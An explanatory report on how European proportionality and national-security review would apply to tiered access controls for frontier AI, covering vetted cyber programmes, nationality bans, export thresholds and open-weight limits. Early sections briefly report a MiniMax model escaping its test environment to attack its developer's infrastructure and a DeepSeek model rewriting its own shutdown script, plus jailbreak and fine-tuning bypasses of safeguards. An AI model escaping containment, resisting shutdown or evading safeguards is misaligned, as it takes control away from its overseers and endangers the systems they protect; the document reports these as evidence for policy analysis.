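# Proportionality tests and tiered access to frontier AI

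## What are tiered access controls, and what does a proportionality test ask of them?

Tiered access means giving different groups of users different models, features or safeguards according to set criteria. AI companies and governments now apply it to frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A company may offer everyone a model with strict filters and offer a security firm the same model with looser ones. A government may go further and forbid foreigners to use the model. Courts in Europe and elsewhere often judge such restrictions by public authorities with a proportionality test, a structured review of whether a restriction with a legitimate aim is suitable, necessary and balanced.

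These controls are hard to judge because attackers and defenders want the same skills. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that when the Chinese company MiniMax tested its new model, M4, the model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported break. It also found and patched serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code, and chained weaknesses together to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. A rule that stops criminals from using M4 to exploit such flaws may also stop volunteers from using it to fix them.

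### Models, weights and services

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. M4 has 2.7 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable ones are now Chinese. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

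The alternative is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only through a service it controls, such as a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model). The developer can then check who opens an account, watch for abuse and cut a user off. It can also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous.

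Filters on the provider's side can make a large difference. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without such filters and 12% with them. The test concerned the model's own conduct rather than criminals' requests, but in both cases the filters only help where they run. DeepSeek's run on its own servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets the model without them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how to govern open-weight models, reports that users can also get past the safeguards inside the model, through fine-tuning or jailbreaking (prompts written to defeat a model's restrictions), and that a developer cannot recall weights after release. A developer can therefore tighten or loosen access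 to a service if its first choice proves wrong, but it cannot correct the release of a published model in this way.

### Four controls

Vetted access means checking who a user is, and often what they intend to do, before unlocking a model or a feature. MiniMax has chosen this approach for M4. Ma reports that the company restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited set of compliant research institutions in China.

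A nationality ban denies people access because of their citizenship or residence status, whatever their conduct. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to end all foreign nationals' access to two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer.

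Thresholds determine which models a rule covers. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do in tests. China's draft export controls of October 2026 combine elements of both. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists the criteria for large-model technology: training compute of 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten of certain assessments. The draft does not specify which rankings count.

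Open-weight restrictions limit, delay or attach conditions to the publication of a model's weights, usually while the model stays available as a service. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to host a model as a service does not include approval to release its weights. ChinaTechNews reports that if a model reaches the level of leading closed models in any of four risk areas, DeepSeek will release the weights only after an analysis documents a margin of safety below critical limits. Beijing's draft makes a similar distinction between using a model and possessing it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps.

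Real schemes combine these elements. DeepSeek uses a capability threshold to trigger a restriction on weights. MiniMax's vetting includes a condition that resembles a nationality ban, since a foreign laboratory with a spotless safety record would not qualify as a domestic institution. A reviewer therefore has to assess such a scheme part by part, because checking a laboratory's safety record and checking its country need separate justifications.

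### Whose interests are at stake

A developer that cannot sell access to its model loses revenue, and firms that built products on the model lose a supplier. Researchers outside the vetted group lose a tool and may also be unable to check the work of those inside it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of scientific research, so losses to business and to research both have legal weight in the EU.

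It is less certain whether access controls interfere with freedom of expression. Writing about US law, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime for them should include free-speech protections regardless. Controls that depend on nationality also raise the issue of equal treatment. The Charter prohibits nationality discrimination, but only within the scope of the EU treaties, so many foreigners have less protection than the wording suggests.

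Security is usually the reason for restricting access, but it can also be a reason against it. In its policy, DeepSeek weighs potential misuse against the benefits of open weights, which let defenders run a model on their own machines and let outsiders build new safety tools. A ban that slows down a hospital's security team harms security, and anyone assessing the ban should count that harm.

### Where the test comes from and whom it binds

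German administrative courts developed the proportionality standard in the late nineteenth century to limit the discretion that statutes gave the police. The jurist Fritz Fleiner summarized the idea by saying that the police should not shoot sparrows with cannons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later extended the standard to legislation, and after its 1958 judgment on the licensing of pharmacies, German courts came to apply it in a fixed sequence of steps. The European Court of Human Rights also uses proportionality to review restrictions on the rights in the European Convention.

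In EU law, the principle of proportionality developed through court judgments. Remien (2012), in *Principle of Proportionality*, traces it to a 1956 case, finds that it became important from 1970, and identifies German administrative law as its most likely model. Lawyers still quote the formula from the Court of Justice's judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990). Under it, a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for its legitimate objectives, the authority must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

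The principle binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they restrict freedoms that EU law guarantees. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), judges usually strike down the EU's own acts only when they are manifestly disproportionate, but usually require national measures to use the least restrictive means. Remien reports that critics call this a double standard. His example is the 1994 judgment on the EU's banana market, in which the Court declined to replace the Council's assessment with its own. Courts often give authorities still more room when the stated reason is national security.

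The proportionality principle mostly does not apply to private companies. Remien firmly rejects a general proportionality test for private actions because it would restrict private autonomy too much. One exception is the 1995 *Bosman* case on football's transfer rules, where a private body's rules restricted free movement and the Court demanded a justification. Even then, the private body seems to have had a wider choice of justifications than a state would. So MiniMax and DeepSeek need not prove to any European court that their release policies are proportionate, though a European ministry that imposed the same policies by decree might have to. The test can also be used to argue about a US order or a Chinese export rule, but no local court is obliged to apply it.

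Company schemes still matter to the legal question because they are evidence of what is possible. If a developer already vets its users and the vetting works, a government that prefers a total ban has to explain why vetting would not be enough.

### The steps in order

Article 52(1) of the Charter (European Union, 2012) requires any limitation on a Charter right to have a basis in law and to respect the essence of the right. The law must also define how far the interference goes. State-run vetted access is a scheme that requires permission in advance, and Remien collects further conditions for such schemes from the case law. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, the firms concerned must know them beforehand, and anyone the scheme restricts must have a legal remedy. An agency that approved users one at a time on unpublished grounds would struggle to meet these conditions even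 if each decision were sensible.

Next, Article 52(1) requires the restriction to pursue an objective of general interest that the Union recognises, or to protect other people's rights. Few would dispute that preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons qualifies. How precisely the authority states its aim is a harder issue, because every later step measures the restriction against that aim. China's ministries, for instance, say their draft controls should prevent loss of control and the improper spread of technology. Almost any export rule contributes something to an aim that wide. If the aim were narrower, such as stopping criminals from using models to write malicious code, a reviewer could ask how many criminals the rule stops.

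A restriction is suitable if it contributes to its aim and does so consistently. The first requirement is easy to meet. In a 1973 case the Court of Justice required only that a measure not look clearly unsuitable when the authority adopted it. The consistency requirement is stricter. In *Centros* (1999) a state defended a minimum-capital rule as protection for creditors, and the Court found the rule unsuitable because the state did not impose it on genuinely foreign companies. An access control has the same weakness if it blocks one model as too dangerous but leaves an equally capable one open to the same people.

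A measure is necessary only if no equally effective measure would restrict people less, and most European cases are decided on this question. In 1987, for example, the Court ruled that Germany could not reserve the name "beer" for drinks that met its purity law, because a label listing the contents could protect consumers just as well. The Court also accepts prior authorisation as necessary only where a later check would come too late to be genuinely effective. The developer of a hosted AI service can often monitor users and cut off abusers, so under this rule a state that requires everyone to be vetted first has to show why monitoring fails, perhaps because one successful request would already do the damage. The case for checking in advance is much stronger for published weights, because there is no account to cut off.

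In disputes over national measures, the state carries the burden of proof. It must submit an analysis and precise facts; a general reference to danger is not enough. Under the ordinary rules, a state would struggle to meet this burden if its restriction were secret or unexplained.

The last step is balancing, which requires that the burden of the restriction not clearly outweigh its benefit. In practice the Court of Justice seldom reaches this step. Remien's impression is that it plays a marginal role, and that judges who call a measure "not disproportionate" often mean that it is necessary. This is worrying for AI. If a government declares that it will tolerate no misuse at all, hardly any milder measure is as effective as a ban, so the ban passes the necessity step almost automatically. Balancing is then the only step left that could catch an excessive restriction.

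### Burden and effectiveness as a curve

An authority still needs a way to measure effectiveness or burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, addresses that problem for one narrow use, deciding how much testing a regulator may demand under the EU AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks of those models. Nine of the 22 authors list the regulator, the European AI Office, as an affiliation, though all wrote in a personal capacity, so the article is best read as well-informed thinking from people close to the decision.

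They picture each possible evaluation as a point on a graph, with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Effectiveness means how much the evaluation reveals about the risk. Burden includes money, computing time and staff, as well as intrusiveness, such as demanding access to sensitive parts of a model. Each method of evaluation traces a curve, because a larger sample or better supporting software usually reveals more but adds to the burden. The legal steps then become operations on the graph. Write E(m) for the effectiveness of a measure m and B(m) for its burden.

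- Suitability: E(m) must reach at least some minimum level.
- Necessity: no other measure n exists with E(n) ≥ E(m) and B(n) < B(m).
- Balancing: the regulator picks one of the measures that remain.

The measures that pass the necessity step lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options where more effectiveness always means more burden, with one exception. If two measures impose the same burden and one works better, the less effective one still meets the legal definition of necessity but is not on the frontier. Suitability sets a minimum level of effectiveness, and balancing is the choice of a point on the frontier.

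Mougan and colleagues say a suitable evaluation should, at minimum, be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk at issue, and consistent with sound measurement practice. They leave how much of each is enough to case-by-case judgement with scientific input. For the balancing step, they add two considerations, the current estimate of the model's risk and the provider's capacity to bear the burden.

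Their case study compares three existing methods for evaluating whether a malicious actor could use a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code segments that contain deliberately planted flaws. This test is cheap, and easy enough that a model that fails is probably not dangerous in this way, but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts and covers a wider range of tasks, but running it requires setting up and coordinating several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities, gives the strongest statistical guarantees and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three methods contain evaluations on the frontier, since each reaches some level of effectiveness that the others could match only at a higher burden. A regulator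 might therefore begin with HonestCyberEval and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if warning signs appear.

The argument is careful but contains no measurements. The three methods are ranked by description, without figures for cost or informational value, so the frontier is only a rough outline. One of the authors, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-wrote HonestCyberEval. A cheap screening test saves work only while models fail it. M4 already finds unknown flaws in real software, so a regulator would probably have to go straight to the more expensive methods for models of that class.

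Mougan and colleagues judged evaluations and did not discuss who should have access to a model. Their graph also applies to access controls, with two changes. First, the provider, often a large company that can plan for it, bears the burden of an evaluation, whereas access controls mostly burden users who have done nothing wrong. Second, effectiveness is harder to observe. A laboratory can see how much a test revealed, but blocking an attacker may not prevent the attempt, since the attacker may turn to another model.

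### An invented example

Suppose a government can choose among three ways of controlling access to a model. All the numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that blocked attackers do not go elsewhere.

| Measure | Misuse attempts stopped, out of 100 | Legitimate users shut out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1,000 |
| B | 90 | 200 |
| C | 95 | 900 |

All three measures stop most attempts, so all three are suitable if the minimum for suitability is modest. Measure A fails the necessity test because B stops exactly as many attempts and shuts out 800 fewer people. C also beats A, stopping more attempts and shutting out 100 fewer people. A fails however grave the threat is, because its extra burden isn't needed to meet that threat.

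The necessity step can't settle the choice between B and C. B restricts far fewer people but is less effective, so it does not count as an equally effective alternative to C. C is more effective but more restrictive, so it does not rule out B. The choice therefore depends on balancing. Moving from B to C stops 5 more attempts and shuts out 700 more people, or 140 people for each extra attempt stopped. If H is the harm of one successful attempt and c is the harm of shutting out one legitimate user, C is justified when 5H is greater than 700c, that is, when H is more than 140 times c. That looks doubtful for petty fraud, but it is probably clearly true for attacks on a city's water supply.

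A court would normally ask whether the burden clearly outweighs the benefit, rather than do this sum itself. Both B and C might pass that test, which would leave the government to choose between them.

The result also depends on treating 90 and 95 as different. Estimates of prevented misuse are rough, and if each could be wrong by five attempts either way, the gap between B and C may be noise. Mougan and colleagues propose that the regulator treat options as equally effective when such differences are negligible, so that only the least burdensome one is necessary. In that case, C fails for the same reason as A. But a government that wants C can define its aim as stopping at least 95 attempts in 100. B then misses the target, C is the only measure left, and a court that skips the balancing step would never consider the 700 additional people whom C shuts out.

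## Does the test still apply when a government cites national security?

In EU law, the proportionality test still applies whenever the restriction affects a field that EU law governs. A national security claim changes how closely the court checks the authority's facts and judgement. Lawyers call this the intensity of review, and it often determines the outcome.

### The treaty clause on national security

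Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Each state decides what its security requires, but it cannot escape EU law just by citing national security. In *Protectus* (2024), a case about a Slovak company that had lost its security clearance, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected governments' argument that Article 4(2) puts their security measures entirely outside EU law.

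The Court had taken a similar approach to export controls in 1995, when it decided two German cases about dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. In *Werner*, Germany had refused a company a licence to export a vacuum furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, German prosecutors had charged Peter Leifer and others with exporting industrial plant and chemicals to Iraq without licences. The Court held that a rule restricting exports falls under the Community's common commercial policy even if its purpose is foreign policy or security, so Germany had to justify its controls under Community law.

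The Court still accepted much of Germany's position. The Community's export regulation allowed restrictions for public security, and the Court read that term broadly enough to cover a serious disturbance of foreign relations. In *Leifer* it also accepted that a state facing a threat may require exporters to show that their goods are for civil use, and may refuse a licence for goods that are objectively suitable for military use. Nearly every frontier model is suitable for some military use, but a ban based on that alone would probably fail, because the Court tied refusals to specific circumstances, such as the political situation in the destination country.

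A current case is similar. In 2019 Austria let an aircraft maker export a two-seat plane and related technology to Myanmar's air force. In 2023, after Myanmar's army had seized power, Austrian authorities blocked a similar export, arguing that the plane could train military pilots and fly reconnaissance. Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large des biens* reports that Tamara Ćapeta, one of the Court's advocates general, favours a broad reading of "dual-use" but would not give states unlimited discretion to restrict exports. Advocates general are independent advisers whose opinions do not bind the judges.

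### How closely the court looks

In the invented choice between measures B and C, the stricter measure C stops five more misuse attempts in every 100. Under light review, a court asks only whether the government's estimates are plainly wrong, so it accepts almost any honest guess. Under strict review, it asks how the government arrived at the figure of five, and C fails the necessity step if no evidence supports that figure.

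The EU Court of Justice usually reviews EU legislation lightly. In *FEDESA*, the veterinary medicines industry challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, and the Court upheld the ban because it was not manifestly inappropriate to its objective. But the EU institutions still have to show that they considered the relevant facts. In 2006 the Court annulled the EU's support scheme for cotton because the Council could not show that it had taken labour costs into account.

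The EU Court of Justice looks more closely at national measures that restrict free movement and at any serious interference with fundamental rights, even by the EU itself. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's communications data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar applied the strict standard to a Belgian data-retention law in September 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (CJEU, 2026), he said that such an interference must, among other things, be strictly necessary. He also objected that Belgium had left essential elements of the scheme to the telecoms providers, which could decide in some circumstances what data to keep. A state that ordered AI companies to vet their users but let the companies set the criteria would be open to the same criticism.

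National security carries extra weight in this kind of review. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed governments to order the general retention of traffic and location data when they face a serious threat to national security, but not to fight ordinary crime. The threat had to be genuine and either present or foreseeable, the order had to be limited in time, and a court or an independent body had to be able to review it.

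The standard depends partly on who acts, so the same restriction could face closer review if a single member state imposed it than if the EU did. The law firm Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) describes a proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that would let the Commission order network operators to remove components from designated high-risk countries. A similar EU-wide rule for AI models would probably get the lighter standard, unless it seriously affected a Charter right such as the freedom of scientific research.

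### Who has to prove what

A member state that relies on a security exception still bears its usual burden of proof. Finland tried to justify importing military equipment without paying EU customs duties, and in 2009 the Court held that Finland had not shown why its security required this. Someone who challenges EU legislation has a harder task, because they must show that the measure is manifestly wrong.

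*Leifer*, however, lets a state demand proof from the person seeking permission. That fits with the state's duty to prove the threat if each side proves what it is in a position to know. The state has good reason to ask the exporter what the furnace is for only after it has proved the threat. A vetting scheme for an AI model divides the burden of proof in the same way when it asks a security firm to document its business.

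### Huawei equipment in Estonia

The closest European case to a government restriction on AI models concerns mobile phone networks. Elisa Eesti, the Estonian subsidiary of a Finnish telecoms company, used Ericsson and Nokia equipment in the core of its network and Huawei equipment in the radio network that connects phones to it. Estonian law requires operators to get approval for their hardware and software. When Elisa applied in 2022, the authorities classed Huawei as a high-risk supplier and granted only temporary permits for its equipment, lasting until the end of 2025 for Elisa's 5G network and the end of 2029 for its older ones.

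The authorities' main reason was the manufacturer's identity. Estonia judges producers by 12 criteria, and Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* lists four that Huawei meets, all about its home country. They include whether the country has carried out cyberattacks on EU member states and whether it subjects companies to state authority without independent judicial control. Elisa objected that nobody had shown that a risk existed, how likely it was, or what damage it could cause. The Tallinn Administrative Court referred the dispute, *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24), to the Court of Justice.

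Ćapeta gave her opinion on 19 March 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected a judgment later in the year, but the Court does not appear to have issued one by early December. The Court often follows its advocates general, so the opinion is the best available guide, though it is not yet law.

She concluded that member states may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security. EU law still applies, since the European Electronic Communications Code requires states to keep networks secure. She also treated Estonia's prior approval requirement as a restriction on the freedom to provide a network, rather than as a condition of doing business, which courts would review less closely. The same reasoning would apply to a government that presented a licensing scheme for AI users as a mere condition of market access.

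Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash* quotes Ćapeta as saying that a restriction must be justified by a risk that is "genuine, present and sufficiently serious" in the particular case. General suspicion of a country is not enough. The national court must check whether the authorities assessed how the operator would use the equipment, whether the risks of the manufacturer's home state extend to the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer's risks extend to the specific hardware and software.

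Other parts of the opinion make this less demanding than it sounds. Ćapeta wrote that judging the risk of a manufacturer or its equipment takes deep technical, political and security knowledge, and that the assessment "cannot be made by the EU Courts". MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that the authorities need only give reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk. They may also draw on non-binding EU documents, such as the coordinated risk assessments of 5G networks, which identified Huawei as a materially higher risk. According to Covington, Ćapeta broadly approved of the level of detail that Estonia's regime requires. A government that documents each link between the country, the company and the equipment will probably pass, even if it never finds a flaw in a particular device. Elisa nevertheless welcomed the opinion for its emphasis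 on judicial review and a real proportionality check.

The argument applies readily to a state that wants to keep a foreign-made AI model out of its ministries or power grid, since the supplier is again the source of the risk. Access controls are different because the danger comes from the user. Under Ćapeta's reasoning, a government restricting access would have to connect the risk from a foreign state to the particular user, and then to what that user would probably do with the model.

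### Who pays

Elisa also argued that Estonia had in effect taken its property. Ćapeta disagreed, because the company could keep using the equipment until the deadlines. She classed the measure as a limit on the use of property, for which the state in principle owes no compensation. Compensation may still be due if the national court finds the burden on the company disproportionately heavy, even if the restriction was necessary. MediaLaws lists what that court should consider, including which market risks a prudent operator could have anticipated and whether the company had enough time to adapt, counting from the day the government first proposed the law.

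Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that a Copenhagen court has since awarded damages to the operator TDC NET because the removal of Huawei equipment from its network had gone beyond what the rules required. The sum is modest, but the ruling shows that an overbroad security order can cost the state money.

Customers of an AI service have a weaker claim to compensation than the owner of a radio mast, because a subscription probably does not count as property. But they may get far less notice. Elisa had years to replace its equipment, whereas a government can order a provider to switch off a hosted model immediately.

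### Evidence that only the government has seen

The leading European case on secret evidence concerns sanctions. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 because the EU had never told him the grounds. The Commission then sent him the UN committee's short summary of reasons and kept him on the list, so he sued again.

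In the second *Kadi* judgment (2013) the Court set out how judges should handle such a case. The authority must show that at least one of its reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. It may ask to keep evidence from the person concerned, but it can't use secrecy as a reason to withhold that evidence from the judges, who examine it and decide whether security prevents disclosure. If security doesn't prevent disclosure and the authority still refuses, the judges rely only on what the person has seen. If security does prevent it, they look for a compromise such as a summary, and consider how much weight to give evidence the person had no chance to answer.

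The Court then examined each allegation against Kadi. One was that an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia may have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares. The EU authorities had produced no evidence for this claim. None of the other allegations justified the freeze either, and Kadi won.

National courts face the same problem in immigration cases. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how Hungary's security agencies issued opinions that bound the immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the foreigner concerned knew the reasons. The Court of Justice ruled against this system in July 2026, in the case of a man with a Hungarian partner and two Hungarian children whom Hungary had ordered to leave and banned for ten years. He must at least learn the essence of the grounds and be able to use it in court (*EU citizenship*, CJEU, 2026). Hungary had begun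 to let a public prosecutor read the secret file in such cases, but the Court found this insufficient. If the authorities refuse to disclose their grounds, the judge must assess the decision solely on what they did disclose.

Companies can probably expect something similar. In September 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi gave his opinion on two firms that Lithuania had excluded from public contracts, one for cars and one for railway equipment, over alleged links to hostile foreign entities. According to the Court's summary, *Avocat général Biondi : l'exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité* (CJEU, 2026), he would require a concrete and individual assessment based on recent evidence. He also thinks the firm should learn at least the substance of the decision, without any classified details, and the judge should see the whole file.

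### How far should judges defer?

The usual argument for deferring to governments is their expertise. Few judges can say whether a model that writes working exploits in a test would help a real criminal group, but an intelligence agency at least has people who study such groups. Governments also need to act fast. In its 2008 *Kadi* judgment, the Court accepted that the EU need not warn someone before freezing his assets, because he could move the money. Secrecy matters too, since giving reasons can reveal a source. With AI, it could also reveal the weakness itself, for instance if a government published the prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

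The objection is that when a government merely asserts a risk, nobody can tell whether it assessed that risk carefully. Some evidence comes from Hungary, where courts ordered new procedures after the Court ruled in a 2022 asylum case that applicants must learn the essence of the grounds. In several cases, Matevžič writes, the agencies declared that the person was no longer a risk instead of disclosing why they had thought so. Some of them may have been protecting a source, even if that meant letting a dangerous person stay, but this is unlikely to explain every case. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has litigated these cases for years, and she doesn't say how many there were.

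The arguments for deference also justify less than governments tend to claim. Intelligence officers know about threats, but they have no special knowledge of how many researchers lose a tool or whether a company's monitoring works. Urgency is a reason to impose a measure before explaining it, but that reason weakens each week. Judges can deal with most secrets by reading the file in private, but they then hear only one side. Just Security is right to treat how much intelligence a state must disclose or summarise as an unsolved problem. It seems reasonable for courts to defer most on how serious a threat is and least on whether a milder measure would have worked, because much of the evidence on the latter comes from companies and users.

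### What a government would have to show about an AI model

If a member state cites national security when ordering a provider to offer a model with strong cyber capabilities only to approved users, EU law would probably still apply. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, but the order restricts a service that companies sell across borders. The law authorising the order would itself have to set the approval criteria. Preventing attacks on power stations or hospitals would easily count as public security, which the Court of Justice has understood since the 1980s to include essential public services.

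The government would then need evidence about this particular model. Test results would help most if they showed what the model adds to tools that anyone can already get. They would also have to be recent, because the UK government estimates that open-weight models are only months behind frontier models in cyber capability. An assessment from the previous winter might describe capabilities that attackers can now get by downloading an open-weight model.

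Next, the state would have to explain why the people it excludes are a danger, and why monitoring, account bans or a safety classifier would not protect the public equally well. The provider could point to neighbouring countries that leave access to the model open. This would help its case but not settle it, because the Court has held that one state's looser rules do not make another's stricter rules disproportionate.

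The provider and any user whom the state refuses would be entitled to at least the gist of the reasons, and the judge should see the rest. The government should also set a date for reviewing the order, because the evidence goes out of date quickly. Litigation is slower than that. Elisa's 5G deadline passed eleven weeks before Ćapeta gave her opinion, and newer models might well replace a restricted one before its provider's case reached that stage. The provider's most useful protection may therefore be the national judge's power to suspend the order while the case runs.

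## Is it proportionate to reserve the strongest models for vetted users?

Reserving the strongest models for vetted users is probably proportionate for the most dangerous cyber work, at least during the months when only a few companies have such models. The case is weaker for ordinary defensive work, and weakest where a company refuses applicants without letting them contest the decision. Companies run these schemes themselves and are not bound by the proportionality test, but a government that wrote the same scheme into law would have to defend it at each step of the test.

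### From staged release to Project Glasswing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, and published only a small version of it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, OpenAI's policy director at the time, Jack Clark, expected the technology to be good enough for propaganda within a year or two. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The stages gave people time to look for harm, but OpenAI could not reverse any of them because it had published the weights.

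The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued for structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. Under this approach, the developer would have to limit what users did with the system and stop them from copying or altering it to escape those limits.

Anthropic took this approach in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, all for defensive use (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

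Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In June the company added about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries. It looked for those where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

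### The current programmes

Since October 2026, security teams have applied to Anthropic through a standing programme with three tiers, and the Glasswing partners are moving to the highest. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, governs a set of security products called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

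| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users each | Proof of professional testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development |
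| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users each | The same security controls and more, plus an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised testing of power grids, flight systems and similar targets |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, legal declarations | General models without the outer layer of cyber filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | The same kinds of check, with a separate request | Models trained specially for cyber work |

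OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak in September. For Anthropic, Axios counted more than 200 companies and governments in June, before the current tiers existed.

Approved users don't always get the newest model right away. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers in November, and the other customers were due to get it within weeks. Google runs a similar scheme called Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists because the same problem arises in biology.

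### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public got Fable, which had strong safety classifiers, while a small group of Glasswing partners got Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows the same design.

The public version, Fable, loses little outside security and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The company's figures also show that a model's name is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. With its safeguards off, the general-purpose model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity benchmark where the reserved Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic now grants approved users lighter safeguards on several models, which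 makes more sense than restricting one model by name.

Fable's classifiers have to separate harmless requests from harmful ones, and many requests are ambiguous. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly dangerous, but a request to find vulnerabilities in a program could come from an attacker or from the program's owner. The classifiers block both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they also block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the harm from small bypasses, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only something harmless.

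Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier launch and expected it to frustrate users. The new classifier that helped end the US government's ban in June also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, an older model answered instead, so users could still get an answer, though a worse one. Anthropic's announcement gives a success rate for the classifier but no figure for the harmless requests it blocks, and a reviewer would need both to judge proportionality.

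Some invented numbers show why the second figure matters. Suppose 100,000 requests about security reach a public model and 100 of them are harmful. A narrow margin blocks 90 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones, and a wide margin blocks 98 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Widening the margin blocks 8 more harmful requests and 8,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. But if professional defenders sent 7,000 of the 10,000 blocked harmless requests, a vetted tier for them would leave only 3,000 blocked, and attackers would gain nothing unless they passed the vetting. So a vetted tier can make strict public filters easier to justify.

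OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or getting around a login, at different access tiers. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red users could get, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters, but the model itself still refuses these requests, so Blue helps with more ordinary defensive work.

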